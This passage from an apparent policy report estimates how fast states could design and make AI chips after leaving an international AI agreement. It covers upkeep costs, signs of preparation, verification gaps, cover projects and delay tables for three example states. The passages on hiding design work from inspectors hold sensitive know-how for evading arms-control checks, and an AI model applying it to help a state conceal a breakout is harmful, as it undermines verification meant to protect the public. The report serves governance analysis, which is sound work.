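| The same layout, after the fab changes its process | The change itself | 5–8 months for a port |
| Memory connection | A new generation of memory | 12–20 months for an experienced team |
| Licence keys for design software | Expiry after one to three years | None if the vendor renews them |
| Mask set | Contamination, or a change to the layout | Weeks to a few months |

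Long-dated licence keys are useful mainly because the other items a state prepares need repair. A state with a two-year-old layout, for example, needs at least a design-rule checker. Making masks in advance would save weeks or months, but the state would have to involve a mask maker before it withdrew.

Memory standards change about every three years. The industry published the HBM3 standard in January 2022 and HBM4 in April 2025.

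Retaining engineers who know a chip is harder than storing its design files and software. If 10% of those engineers leave each year, 59% remain after five years and 35% after ten.

A treaty that holds back chip factories could accidentally slow this ageing and keep old designs usable for longer. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components", which would probably include both new factory processes and new kinds of memory. If factories stopped changing their processes, a layout finished in the first year might still be printable in the tenth.

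### What it costs to keep one design current

Suppose the factory changes its process and memory makers introduce a new generation every three years. The state then has to port its design and develop a new memory connection just as often. The table uses the staffing figures and the $350,000 per engineer-year from the estimate for a new design. The other assumptions are 30 engineers for the memory connection and a permanent team of 30 for firmware, test programs and small repairs.

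| Work over three years | Engineer-years | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Port, including a fifth of the original verification | 50–88 | 17–31 |
| New memory connection | 30–50 | 10–18 |
| Permanent team | 90 | 32 |
| Total | 170–228 | 60–80 |
| Average per year | 57–76 | 20–27 |

Test chips and masks would cost extra, but a government that can run an advanced factory could easily pay $20 million to $27 million a year. The upkeep would also need few people. Huawei's HiSilicon had more than 7,000 staff in 2020, according to Caixin's *Huawei Persists in Developing Cutting-Edge Semiconductors* (2021), so the work would occupy about 1% of them.

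Huawei has already kept a much larger team through a period without a factory. In April 2021 Eric Xu said the company would keep HiSilicon for as long as it could, although no manufacturer would make its chips, according to South China Morning Post's *Huawei under no ‘illusion’ about US lifting sanctions*. Zhang (2021) reported in *Huawei says it will keep HiSilicon team and has no profit claims* that Xu did not require the unit to make a profit and said it could keep "preparing for the future". Some engineers left in 2020 as the sanctions took effect, according to Tom's Hardware. But enough remained for Huawei to release a new phone processor in 2023. This shows that a rich company can keep its design capacity for about three years. It is weak evidence about the effect of a ban on design work, because HiSilicon's engineers were free to keep designing.

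### What proposed agreements would catch

Most proposals track chips, so they barely address designs that nobody has manufactured. Koopmanschap and Barten list 11 kinds of control on new hardware, and none of them covers chip designs.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, by Scher and colleagues, lists "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips" as restricted research. *Article VIII*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same wording. A technical body would either ban each activity or class it as controlled, meaning that it could continue under monitoring. Scher and colleagues say they included chip design because efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

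That wording may not cover a breakout chip. It sets no baseline that a new chip must outperform, and a useful breakout chip could be much slower than an H100. A port of an existing chip might also fall outside the clause, and a design finished before the agreement began would. The technical body could close these gaps because it can change what counts as restricted research.

Several other measures involve checking chips. For agreements that require monitoring mechanisms inside each chip, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could evaluate chip designs and compare them with a few randomly chosen chips. This would confirm that the factory built the mechanisms correctly and that nobody added a way around them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) would let inspectors take samples midway through production for a similar purpose. Baker also wants to check that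 chips have required design features. A state would have no reason to submit a secret design for any of these checks, and there would be no chips to sample.

To monitor chip design, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes that Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens and the factories that issue process design kits limit their tools to legitimate organisations doing permitted work. Scher ranks this fourth among 12 ways of monitoring declared organisations, but considers it relevant only if the agreement restricts research on better AI chips. The limits would not affect a team using Chinese or open-source tools unless the suppliers of those tools also took part.

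| Measure | While a team is designing | Once the design is in storage |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of chip production | No | No |
| Comparing sampled chips with their designs | No | No |
| Fab inspections | Only if the team makes a test chip | Only when the state orders masks |
| Monitoring of design tools | Yes, if the vendors cooperate | Only when engineers repair the design |
| Auditors and records at design companies | Possibly | Possibly, if the files are still there |
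| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possibly | Possibly |

People are therefore the most likely source of a discovery. A new design takes 205 to 388 engineer-years. If each engineer-year carried a 0.1% chance that the engineer would report the secret work, the chance of a report would be 19% to 32%. Ten years of upkeep would add 570 to 760 engineer-years, with a 43% to 53% chance of a report in that period. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the real rate could be far lower in a state that punishes informers harshly. But the comparison suggests that maintaining a secret design for a decade is riskier than creating it.

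Engineers may also see nothing to report if the agreement permits the design work. Where the work is illegal, Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers through a scheme modelled on a US financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Inspectors who received a tip might still be unable to act on it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the US-Chinese executive council, so either country could veto an inspection of its own design companies. The host would also have up to 24 hours to grant access. Inspectors could search people leaving the site, but engineers could use the delay to erase or encrypt files.

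Finke warns that if AI developers expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse, they could use its last months to prepare. Chip designers could do the same, and they would know when the layout had to be finished.

### Cover from permitted chips

Phone processor projects are good cover for most AI chip design work. Their designers use the same factory files, cell libraries and software as AI chip designers, and modern phone processors contain small matrix engines. Huawei has used its Da Vinci core architecture in both its Ascend AI chips and some of its Kirin phone processors. Verifying a phone core reduces the work needed to verify an AI chip. The main features that would not fit a phone project are a connection to high-bandwidth memory, fast links between chips, and a very large processor.

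Designing graphics chips could serve as a cover for more of the work, and some graphics chips are already fast enough to be useful in a breakout. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, and a state could design a card of that class openly, without a secret project. Scher and colleagues include graphics processors in their definition of AI chips, so the draft would track the finished cards. But they expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory, and that test would miss a chip designed to use graphics or phone memory.

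Chips sold only for inference (running finished models) are poor evidence of restraint. Scher and Thiergart think some could be repurposed for training without much effort, and give Amazon's Inferentia as an example. They say designers would have to make inference-only chips deliberately bad at training for the chips to reassure other governments. Some may already be bad at it, because they can perform operations only in a fixed order.

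An agreement that banned all this work would shut down much of the electronics industry, so some cover for preparations will always exist. An inspector can still look for parts that the declared product doesn't need, such as a high-bandwidth memory connection in a project described as a phone chip.

### Signs of preparation

The table lists the main signs and when each would probably appear, counted back from the point at which the state could order masks. The times come from the earlier schedules for ports and new designs.

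| Sign | Months before masks | Innocent explanation | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring or reassignment of chip engineers | 18–36 | A new product line | Readers of job advertisements, interviewers, intelligence agencies |
| Heavier use of design tools, or larger and longer licences | 12–24 | A new phone or car chip, or fear of another cut-off like that of 2025 | The software vendor, and its government if the vendor reports it |
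| Emulator orders | 12–24 | Any large chip, or replacement of old machines | Emulator makers and customs officers |
| Test-chip runs | About 9 | Tuning a new process, which every factory does | Factory staff, inspectors in the fab, the packaging company |
| Block licences for a process with no declared product | 5–8 | A cancelled product, or a supplier's trial | The block vendor and the factory |
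| An order for a full mask set | 0 | A permitted chip | The mask maker and inspectors in the fab |

Most of these signs are weak on their own. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a state is preparing to withdraw at 10%, and heavy use of design software is twice as likely if the state is preparing as if it is not. Seeing that sign raises the estimate to 18%. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to 47%. In practice the signs are rarely independent, because a company starting a new phone chip would also hire engineers, buy licences and order emulators at about the same time.

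A more specific sign can be stronger evidence than all three together. Suppose a state with no declared AI chip licensed a high-bandwidth memory interface for its own manufacturing process. If that were ten times as likely during preparation as otherwise, it alone would raise the estimated probability that the state was preparing to withdraw from 10% to 53%. Mask orders can also be specific, because a mask set shows the size of the processor. An Ascend 950 processor is about three times the size of one of Huawei's phone processors. An inspector who compared every mask set with a declared product would notice the difference, but only once the state was ready to manufacture.

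Foreign governments can see a state's purchases of design software and licensed blocks only while their own companies are the suppliers. They would lose this information if they banned sales of design software or if the state switched to domestic tools. Ordinary sales during an agreement therefore help the other parties watch for preparations to withdraw.

Hiring may become a weaker sign of preparation. Wang notes that in June 2026 Cadence announced what it called the first fully autonomous "virtual engineer" for chip design. If such systems did half the upkeep, the team in the cost estimate would shrink to about 30 or 40 people, and the work would leave more traces in the use of AI models. Scher suggests screening model outputs for signs of restricted research, but this works only for models running on chips that inspectors already monitor.

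### Whether a freeze on design work would last

Supporters of limits on factories and chips argue that nobody can un-invent a design. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* recounts Jonathan Schell's equivalent argument about nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the best-known test, the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. An American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts apparently found credible.

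MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of the skill of designing nuclear weapons exists only in people. If design work stopped and nobody trained successors, a later programme would partly have to reinvent the weapon. They recall in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. Christopher Ford, a former US official quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, also thinks that such skills can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long break.

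Chip design differs from both cases. A new AI chip takes roughly a hundred times as much work as the three physicists' paper design, so a small group starting from public information would struggle. But a chip team leaves far more in writing than bomb designers could, because the logic, tests and layout are all files that software can read. Most of its engineers would also keep practising on permitted chips. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. A similar scheme for chip designers would make secret work less tempting but also keep their skills fresh.

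Skill in designing fast memory connections is the most likely to fade, and an inexperienced team takes far longer to design them than an experienced one. A freeze on that work would limit a breakout more than a freeze on processor logic.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accepts that a determined state could probably rebuild its weapons whatever the cost, and so treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. The two positions on chip designs can be compared in the same way, by the number of months that a freeze adds. The table applies the ageing estimates to a state that starts with a signed-off layout, assuming no head start and a factory that needs nine months to prepare. The longer times are judgements.

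| Situation at withdrawal | Design months left | Design delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of freeze, same process and memory | 1–3 | 0 |
| Five years, new process, memory connection available | 6–10 | 0–1 |
| Five years, new process and new memory | 12–19 | 3–10 |
| Ten years, new process and new memory, few of the original staff | 18–30 | 9–21 |
| Ten years, with a secret upkeep team | 0–2 | 0 |

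A factory already making phone processors might need only three months to prepare, which would lengthen each delay in the middle three rows by up to six months.

A freeze on design therefore adds substantial time only if the factory and its memory supply keep advancing. An agreement that froze all three would leave the state near the first row. A secret team of 57 to 76 people could cancel even the longest delay. Scher informally guesses that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If chip design responded in the same way, a company the size of HiSilicon would still have at least 70 people at work, about enough for such a team.

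The case for limiting factories and chips is much stronger for China, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, which already make AI chips at home. A freeze is more useful against states at level 0, because they would have to hide a whole new design project before they had anything to maintain. These states usually have fewer chip engineers, so a sudden shift of a few hundred of them would be easier to notice.

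## A worked estimate for three kinds of state

This section applies the design-delay formula, with real durations, to three example states. State A already makes an AI accelerator in its declared fab (level 4), as China does at SMIC. State B has the full design files for an accelerator made in a foreign fab (level 2), much as Intel does with Gaudi 3. State C has an advanced fab but no accelerator design (level 0), like Ireland with its Intel plant. The design delay is D = max(0, Td − H − Tf), where Td is the design work left, H the head start and Tf the time the fab needs before it can take masks, all in months. H is zero unless stated.

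### How soon the fab could take masks

The estimates assume that Tf, the time a fab needs to switch to AI chips in a hurry, is either 6 or 12 months. Nobody has published a figure for it.

The closest documented case supports 12 months. Texas Instruments' *TI's latest 300-millimeter wafer fab in Lehi, Utah, begins production* (2022) reports that the company was making analogue and embedded chips in a former Micron memory fab about a year after buying it. The fab was fairly empty at the sale, according to SemiAnalysis' *Micron Sells 3D X-Point Lehi, Utah Fab to Texas Instruments For $1.5B*, and Texas Instruments installed its own machines for 65- and 45-nanometre processes. It knew these old processes well and was free to buy machines. A state that had left the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would find machines much harder to buy, because members would normally refuse to sell them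 to non-members.

Six months is plausible for a fab that already makes phone processors on the right process, since it needs no new machines. A working process can also reach full volume quickly. Cadence reports that TSMC's 16-nanometre process took only three months.

If the fab lacks the process altogether, the design hardly matters. SMIC took two years to go from 14 to 7 nanometres, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC achieves 7-nm tech breakthrough*. With a Tf of 24 months, neither B nor C would have any design delay in the estimates below.

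### From masks to the first wafers

Other governments also want to know how soon the state will have chips after it orders masks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before 7-nanometre chips were in volume production, projected that each mask would take about 9.5 days to make. A 2019 survey that Semiconductor Engineering later reported found an average of 11 days. A 7-nanometre chip made without EUV machines needs 80 to 85 mask layers. Making 80 masks one after another would take more than two years, so mask makers must work on many at once. The fab can start printing when the first masks arrive.

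An average fab takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take 0.8, so the wafers need between 64 days (80 layers at 0.8) and 128 days (85 layers at 1.5). The first masks add about ten days, so the first wafers would be finished two and a half to four and a half months after the order. Wafers spend much of that time waiting for machines, so a fab that cleared its lines for one urgent chip should be near the fast end. A new process would be nearer the slow end.

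Testing and packaging come next. TechNode (2025), citing Reuters, puts the usual time from tape-out to a finished chip at about six months, or less for a customer that pays extra for faster production. The estimates below use six months.

### Results with no head start

State A has no design delay. If its fab never stopped making the accelerator, it also avoids the 6- or 12-month wait for a conversion. It loses this advantage if the fab has changed its process or the right memory is no longer available. Porting the design to the new process would take 5 to 8 months, which would add 0 to 2 months if the fab's conversion takes 6 months and nothing if it takes 12. Designing a new memory connection would take 12 to 19 months, which would add 6 to 13 months to a 6-month conversion or 0 to 7 months to a 12-month one.

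State B has to do the same work from the start. If every hard block, including the memory connection, already exists for its fab's process, the port takes 5 to 8 months and the delay is 0 to 2 months with the faster fab. If B has to design a memory connection, the delay is 6 to 13 months with the faster fab and 0 to 7 months with the slower one. The low figures assume that B skips the test chip, as a state in a hurry probably would.

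B's port could be much shorter if its fab ran a close relative of the original process. TSMC says its N6 process keeps the design rules, transistor models and design blocks of N7, so customers can tape out an N7 layout again on N6. Doing so would take little more than repeating the final checks.

For State C, 12 to 24 months of design work gives a delay of 6 to 18 months with the faster fab and 0 to 12 months with the slower one. The 12 to 24 months starts when engineers begin writing RTL, so it suits a strong team that copies the outline of an existing chip. At a normal company's pace of 18 to 36 months, the delay would be 12 to 30 months with the faster fab and 6 to 24 months with the slower one.

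C orders masks between months 12 and 24 whichever fab it has, so a faster fab would only wait longer for the design. Removing machines from C's fab would not delay C unless the repairs took longer than the design. The same measure would delay A by one month for each month of repairs.

| State | Finished chips, 6-month fab | Finished chips, 12-month fab |
|---|---|---|
| A (converted fab) | Month 12 | Month 18 |
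| B, memory connection exists | Month 12–14 | Month 18 |
| B, new memory connection | Month 18–25 | Month 18–25 |
| C | Month 18–30 | Month 18–30 |

With the slower fab, the fastest version of C would have chips in the same month as A.

### Whether nine months is a realistic design time

One recent chip suggests that C could be faster. OpenAI (2026) says it and Broadcom took nine months from initial design to tape-out for Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, with OpenAI's own models speeding up parts of the work. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Tom's Hardware) estimates the chip's main processor at about 840 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can print, with six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A nine-month design would delay C by three months with the faster fab and not at all with the slower one.

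But the nine months probably leave out earlier work. Fortune (2024) reported in October that OpenAI had about 20 chip engineers, some of whom had helped design Google's TPUs, and was already working with Broadcom. In February 2025 TechNode described an OpenAI plan to tape out a training chip in the first half of that year. Jalapeño is for inference, so OpenAI may have changed its plans and started again with a team that had already learned a good deal. Jalapeño samples were running in June 2026. If they took the usual six months to make, tape-out was around December 2025, about 14 months after the Fortune report.

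OpenAI also had help that C might lack. Broadcom supplied connectivity expertise, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), and Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom reuses its own logic in chips for different customers. Fourteen months is the better comparison for a state starting from nothing, and is within the 12-to-24-month range. To avoid underestimating an American or other well-supported team, an assessor should still run the nine-month case.

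### Changing one input at a time

Each table cell gives the design delay in months, first for a fab that needs 6 months and then for one that needs 12. Figures for C are rounded to whole months.

| Change | A | B, memory connection exists | B, new memory connection | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0–2 / 0 | 6–13 / 0–7 | 6–18 / 0–12 |
| Software keys expire and the team switches tools | 0 / 0 | 4.5–9 / 0–3 | 9–14 / 3–8 | 8–22 / 2–16 |
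| AI halves implementation time | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6–13 / 0–7 | 4–14 / 0–8 |
| Design starts secretly a year early | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0–1 / 0 | 0–6 / 0 |
| First chip needs a respin | 0 / 0 | No change, but good chips come 6–12 months later | No change, but good chips come 6–12 months later | No change, but good chips come 6–12 months later |

A change affects the delay only once it uses up the design team's spare time. B with an existing memory connection and a 12-month fab has four to seven months to spare, so most changes don't affect it. C usually has none, and in that case every month added to the design adds a month to the delay.

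The row on software keys assumes a cut-off at withdrawal, one-year keys, and the same three months of set-up and 1.5-fold slowdown as the earlier layout example. B's port then takes 10.5 to 15 months instead of 5 to 8. The cut-off delays C by only two to four months, because its engineers can set up the new tools while their colleagues verify the logic. If B also needs a new memory connection, an untested one is ready in month 10, in time for a layout that finishes in month 15. A tested one is ready in month 17 and then takes three months to fit in.

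These figures apply only to China and to states that can buy its design tools. In other states, design work stops when the software license keys expire, except in the United States, which controls the vendors.

AI that halves implementation time saves C two to four months. It saves B about two months on a port that was already fast enough, and no time if B is waiting for a memory connection.

A year of design work done in secret saves C more time than anything else in the table. A 12-month notice period would save C just as much time if the fab couldn't convert until the period ended.

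A respin adds to the total time even when the fab conversion is long, because it comes after the first masks. State B may finish its port months before a 12-month conversion ends, but without another factory it can't use the spare time to find faults in real chips. State A avoids this problem because it has already corrected its chip.

### Changes that interact

The effects of some changes add up. AI tools and a secret year together would cut C's design work after withdrawal to between zero and about eight months. With the faster fab, the delay would then be at most two and a half months. An assessor who tested each change alone would see delays of up to 14 months and 6 months, and might miss how short the delay is when both apply.

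C's first tape-out comes in month 12 or later, after all its yearly keys have expired, so it has to use replacement tools for any respin. If four months of a 6-to-12-month respin are spent making masks and wafers, and the remaining engineering work takes 1.5 times as long with replacement tools, the respin takes 7 to 16 months. Replacement tools may also miss more timing errors, which would make a respin more likely.

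AI could roughly offset the delay from expired license keys. If AI agents also halved implementation time on the replacement tools, C's delay with the faster fab would be about 5 to 17 months, close to the original 6 to 18. There would be no such saving if the AI were part of Synopsys's or Cadence's own software.

### How far to trust each input

| Input | Value | Confidence | Main weakness | Section with the evidence |
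|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's remaining design work | 0 months | High | Depends on the fab keeping its process and memory supply | Which AI chip designs a state already has |
| Time until the fab takes masks | 6 or 12 months | Low | An assumption, with one loosely similar case | This one |
| New design by a strong team | 12–24 months | Medium | Most projects run late | Designing a new AI chip from the start |
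| Port with all blocks available | 5–8 months | Low to medium | Calculated from shares of a full schedule | Moving an existing design to a different factory's process |
| Port with a new memory connection | 12–19 months | Low | Rests on partial dates from a few cases | Memory and interface blocks the design depends on |
| Life of software keys | 1 year | Medium | Old or second-hand reports | Whether design software keeps working after the vendors cut a country off |
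| Slowdown from replacement tools | 3 months, then 1.5 times | Low | Nobody has published measurements | Whether domestic design software can replace the foreign tools |
| Respin | 6–12 months | Medium | Describes companies that insist on a good product | Designing a new AI chip from the start |
| Mask order to first wafers | 2.5–4.5 months | Medium | Based partly on projections | This one |
| AI's effect on implementation | Half the time | Low | Changes with each generation of models | Designing a new AI chip from the start |
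| Secret head start | 0 or 12 months | Not gradable | Depends on the state's intentions | Preparations made before withdrawal, and the signs they leave |

The design times may be too short because companies often miss their schedules. Semiconductor Engineering reported that 75% of projects in the 2024 survey were late, up from about two thirds historically, and Siemens found that most were still late in 2026. If design in C's slowest case took a quarter longer, it would take 30 months instead of 24, and the delay with the faster fab would rise from 18 months to 24.

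The estimate for a port assumes that verification takes 65% of the time needed for a new design, but Siemens' 2026 participants put it at roughly half. At half, a port that repeated all the other work would take 6 to 12 months, and B's delay with the faster fab would be 0 to 6 months instead of 0 to 2. That is an upper limit, because the other work includes writing the original logic, which a port mostly keeps.

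### Errors that distort the estimate most

If C's design took 24 months and its fab took 12, adding the two times instead of using the longer one would move its mask order from month 24 to month 36.

Counting the first tape-out as success makes the estimate too short, because usable chips come later. Intel first switched on its Ice Lake server chip in December 2018 and launched it in April 2021, according to SemiAnalysis. Tesla taped out its AI5 chip in April 2026, but Electrek (2026) does not expect Tesla to have enough of them for its cars until mid-2027. According to Electrek, a car chip usually takes 12 to 18 months to go from tape-out to volume production. These times are too long for a breakout, because a government could accept less reliable chips than car makers and server customers do. A reasonable estimate allows six months from tape-out to the first finished chips and shows a respin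 as a separate case.

Assuming that a ban on software sales stops all the tools on the first day can make a short delay look endless. Suppose B is in a country with no replacement tools and its port takes five months. A single yearly key would last long enough to finish the port 58% of the time, and three independent keys would all last long enough about one time in five.

The largest error is to apply one state's record to another. Huawei's design arm makes phone, server, AI and network chips, and before the export controls Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, according to SemiAnalysis. Few states have a company with that much experience. A first-time team that also has to design a fast memory connection might need 36 to 48 months, and with the faster fab its delay would be 30 to 42 months rather than 6 to 18. Applying that team's estimate to Samsung or Huawei would be just as serious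 a mistake, because it would badly underestimate them.

Records don't carry over automatically between fabs in the same country either. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* describes small-scale production at Hua Hong, SMIC's main Chinese rival. If China made its Ascend chips at Hua Hong, it would be in State B's position.
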